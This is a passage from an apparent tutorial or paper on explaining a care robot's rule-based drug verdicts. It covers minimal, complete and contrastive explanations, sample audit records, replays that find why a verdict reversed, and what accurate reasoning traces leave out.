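A **minimal** explanation of a statement A is a selection Γ from K that entails A, where no logically weaker selection from K also entails A. In symbols, Γ ⊢ A, and K contains no other selection Γ′ such that Γ ⊢ Γ′ and Γ′ ⊢ A. Suppose drivers must use their lights in bad weather, must use them in the dark, and must pay a toll on motorways. The first two norms minimally explain why drivers must use their lights "in bad weather or in the dark", and the toll norm is excluded because it is irrelevant.

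A **complete** explanation joins all the minimal ones with "or". For the patient with four new entries, it would include both the norm about allergies and the norm about fever during chemotherapy, each with the facts that trigger it. An auditor who sees only one of these has a correct but incomplete explanation.

A **contrastive** explanation names a pair of facts. Fact C rather than fact D explains why someone is obliged to do A rather than permitted to do B if three conditions hold:

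1. C is true, and the duty to do A follows from it.
2. A and B cannot both happen.
3. B would be permitted given D, and either K does not establish D or C entails D.

The definition also works the other way round, for a permission instead of an obligation. In the earlier traffic example, driving a vehicle is forbidden because it is over 12 metres long, rather than only slightly over the limit because of aerodynamic devices. Once someone establishes the more specific fact, it explains why driving is permitted. Similarly, the care robot may not give the drug because the patient is allergic to it, rather than allergic but desensitised.

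The framework is less suited to explaining Monday's permission. Ciabattoni and colleagues explain strong permissions because these follow from particular norms and facts in the knowledge base. They don't explain weak permissions, since that would only mean noting that no contrary obligation applies. The robot's permission depends on there being no contrary obligation, so the auditor needs something like the s(CASP) tree, which shows why the prohibition does not apply.

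Ciabattoni and colleagues also explain norms from a fixed knowledge base, without considering possible updates. The stable explanations defined by Governatori and colleagues cover future additions, but not changes that have already happened. Explaining a change over time requires dated copies of the knowledge base from before and after the change, including the rules in force at each date. It also requires a record of which missing facts each verdict depended on, and enough information about the new facts to tell whether they were already true at the earlier date.

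### A sample audit record

The robot could store this information each time it reaches a verdict. For Ana, the two records might look like this:

| Entry | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Program | drug rules, version 7 | drug rules, version 8 |
| Semantics | answer sets; a verdict must belong to all of them | the same |
| Facts, with source and time | `requested`: from Ana, Monday 8:55 | `requested`: from Ana, Thursday 8:50; `allergic`: from the family doctor's test, true since childhood, entered Wednesday 14:10 |
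| Absences relied on | `allergic`: ward record searched at 9:00, family doctor not asked | `desensitised`: ward record searched at 9:00 |
| Verdict | permitted | forbidden, must alert |
| Action | ward record searched again at 9:19, dose given at 9:20 | dose withheld, nurse called at 9:01 |

The entry for absences includes where the robot looked, because an empty field means little if nobody checked the source that would have filled it. If the robot asked the laboratory's computer and got no reply, the record should show that too, so the auditor can tell a failed search from one that found nothing.

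The record should include the semantics, because it can change the verdict, as it did for the rescue ship inside the banned zone. If the program has several answer sets, the record should also include the one the robot acted on. Otherwise a later run may return a different answer set, and the auditor would be explaining a choice the robot never made.

Besides recording both dates for each fact, the hospital must keep old versions of the rules and must not overwrite old facts. When a fact turns out to be wrong, staff should add a dated correction, so that the auditor can still see which facts the program had on Monday.

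### Replaying the verdict

With these records, an auditor can rerun the program under different conditions to find what caused a reversal. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Carla each got a dose on Monday, and the program prohibited the drug for all three on Thursday. Ana's old allergy was reported late, Ben developed a new allergy, and a new rule about blood thinners applied to Carla. A fourth patient, Eva, already had a recorded allergy on Monday, but someone gave her the drug anyway.

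| Rules | Facts | Ana | Ben | Carla | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's | on record on Monday | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Monday's | now known to have been true on Monday | **forbidden** | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Monday's | true on Thursday | forbidden | **forbidden** | permitted | forbidden |
| Thursday's | true on Thursday | forbidden | forbidden | **forbidden** | forbidden |

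The first run should reproduce Monday's verdict. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete, or the robot used something other than the program, such as a stored verdict. Each later run changes one thing. Ana's verdict changes when the auditor adds information that arrived late, Ben's when the auditor updates the facts to Thursday, and Carla's when the new rules replace the old ones.

Both runs forbid the drug for Eva, so there is no reversal to explain. But the action entry shows that she got a dose, which is a violation. If Eva turned out to have been desensitised before Monday, the second run would permit the drug. The dose would then have been allowed on the full facts, although whoever gave it had ignored the verdict available at the time.

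The replay is only as reliable as the recorded dates. If nobody knows when Ben's allergy began, the auditor should do the second run twice, with and without the allergy. Because the two results differ, the auditor can't tell from the records whether the allergy was recorded late or began after the original verdict.

The table also shows only the first sufficient cause. If Ana had been taking a blood thinner since before Monday, her column would look the same, because the late information already changes the verdict in the second row. Running Thursday's rules on the facts recorded on Monday would show that the new rule was enough by itself.

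### What an accurate trace leaves out

Most of these tools reconstruct the reasoning after the event, as Eiter and colleagues note in their survey. A tree made on Friday can show that Monday's rules and facts support the permission, but not that the robot consulted the program before it gave the drug, so the audit record needs a separate entry for the action.

A trace also cannot show that anyone observed the facts correctly. If a laboratory mixes up samples, the trace will show a valid derivation from a false fact. If the source of the fact is recorded, the auditor knows where to look for the mistake, but someone still has to retest the patient.

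A condition that appears in no rule, such as kidney failure in the earlier example, cannot appear in the tree. The tree can also leave out a factor that affects the verdict indirectly. Ciabattoni and colleagues discuss a German road toll that was offset by an equal tax reduction for owners of cars registered in Germany. The norms include registration but not nationality, so a trace of the rules would not show nationality either. When they add the statements that most people with cars registered in Germany are German and most others are not, a contrastive explanation shows that a driver normally has to pay because they are non-German rather than German. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated this effect as indirect discrimination.

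A robot's facts may be correct but leave out something that matters morally. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, hold that what a robot ought to do should depend on moral principles and the state of the world, not on what the robot knows, but that its explanations have to use its limited knowledge. In their example, patients call a hospital robot without saying how urgent their requests are, because they might exaggerate. The robot must estimate whether someone wants water or needs resuscitation, and it could explain its estimate perfectly and still go to the wrong room.

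The rules themselves may also be wrong. A program with the earlier rule that presumes guilt would produce a short and entirely accurate tree:

```
guilty holds, because
    there is no evidence that innocent holds.
```
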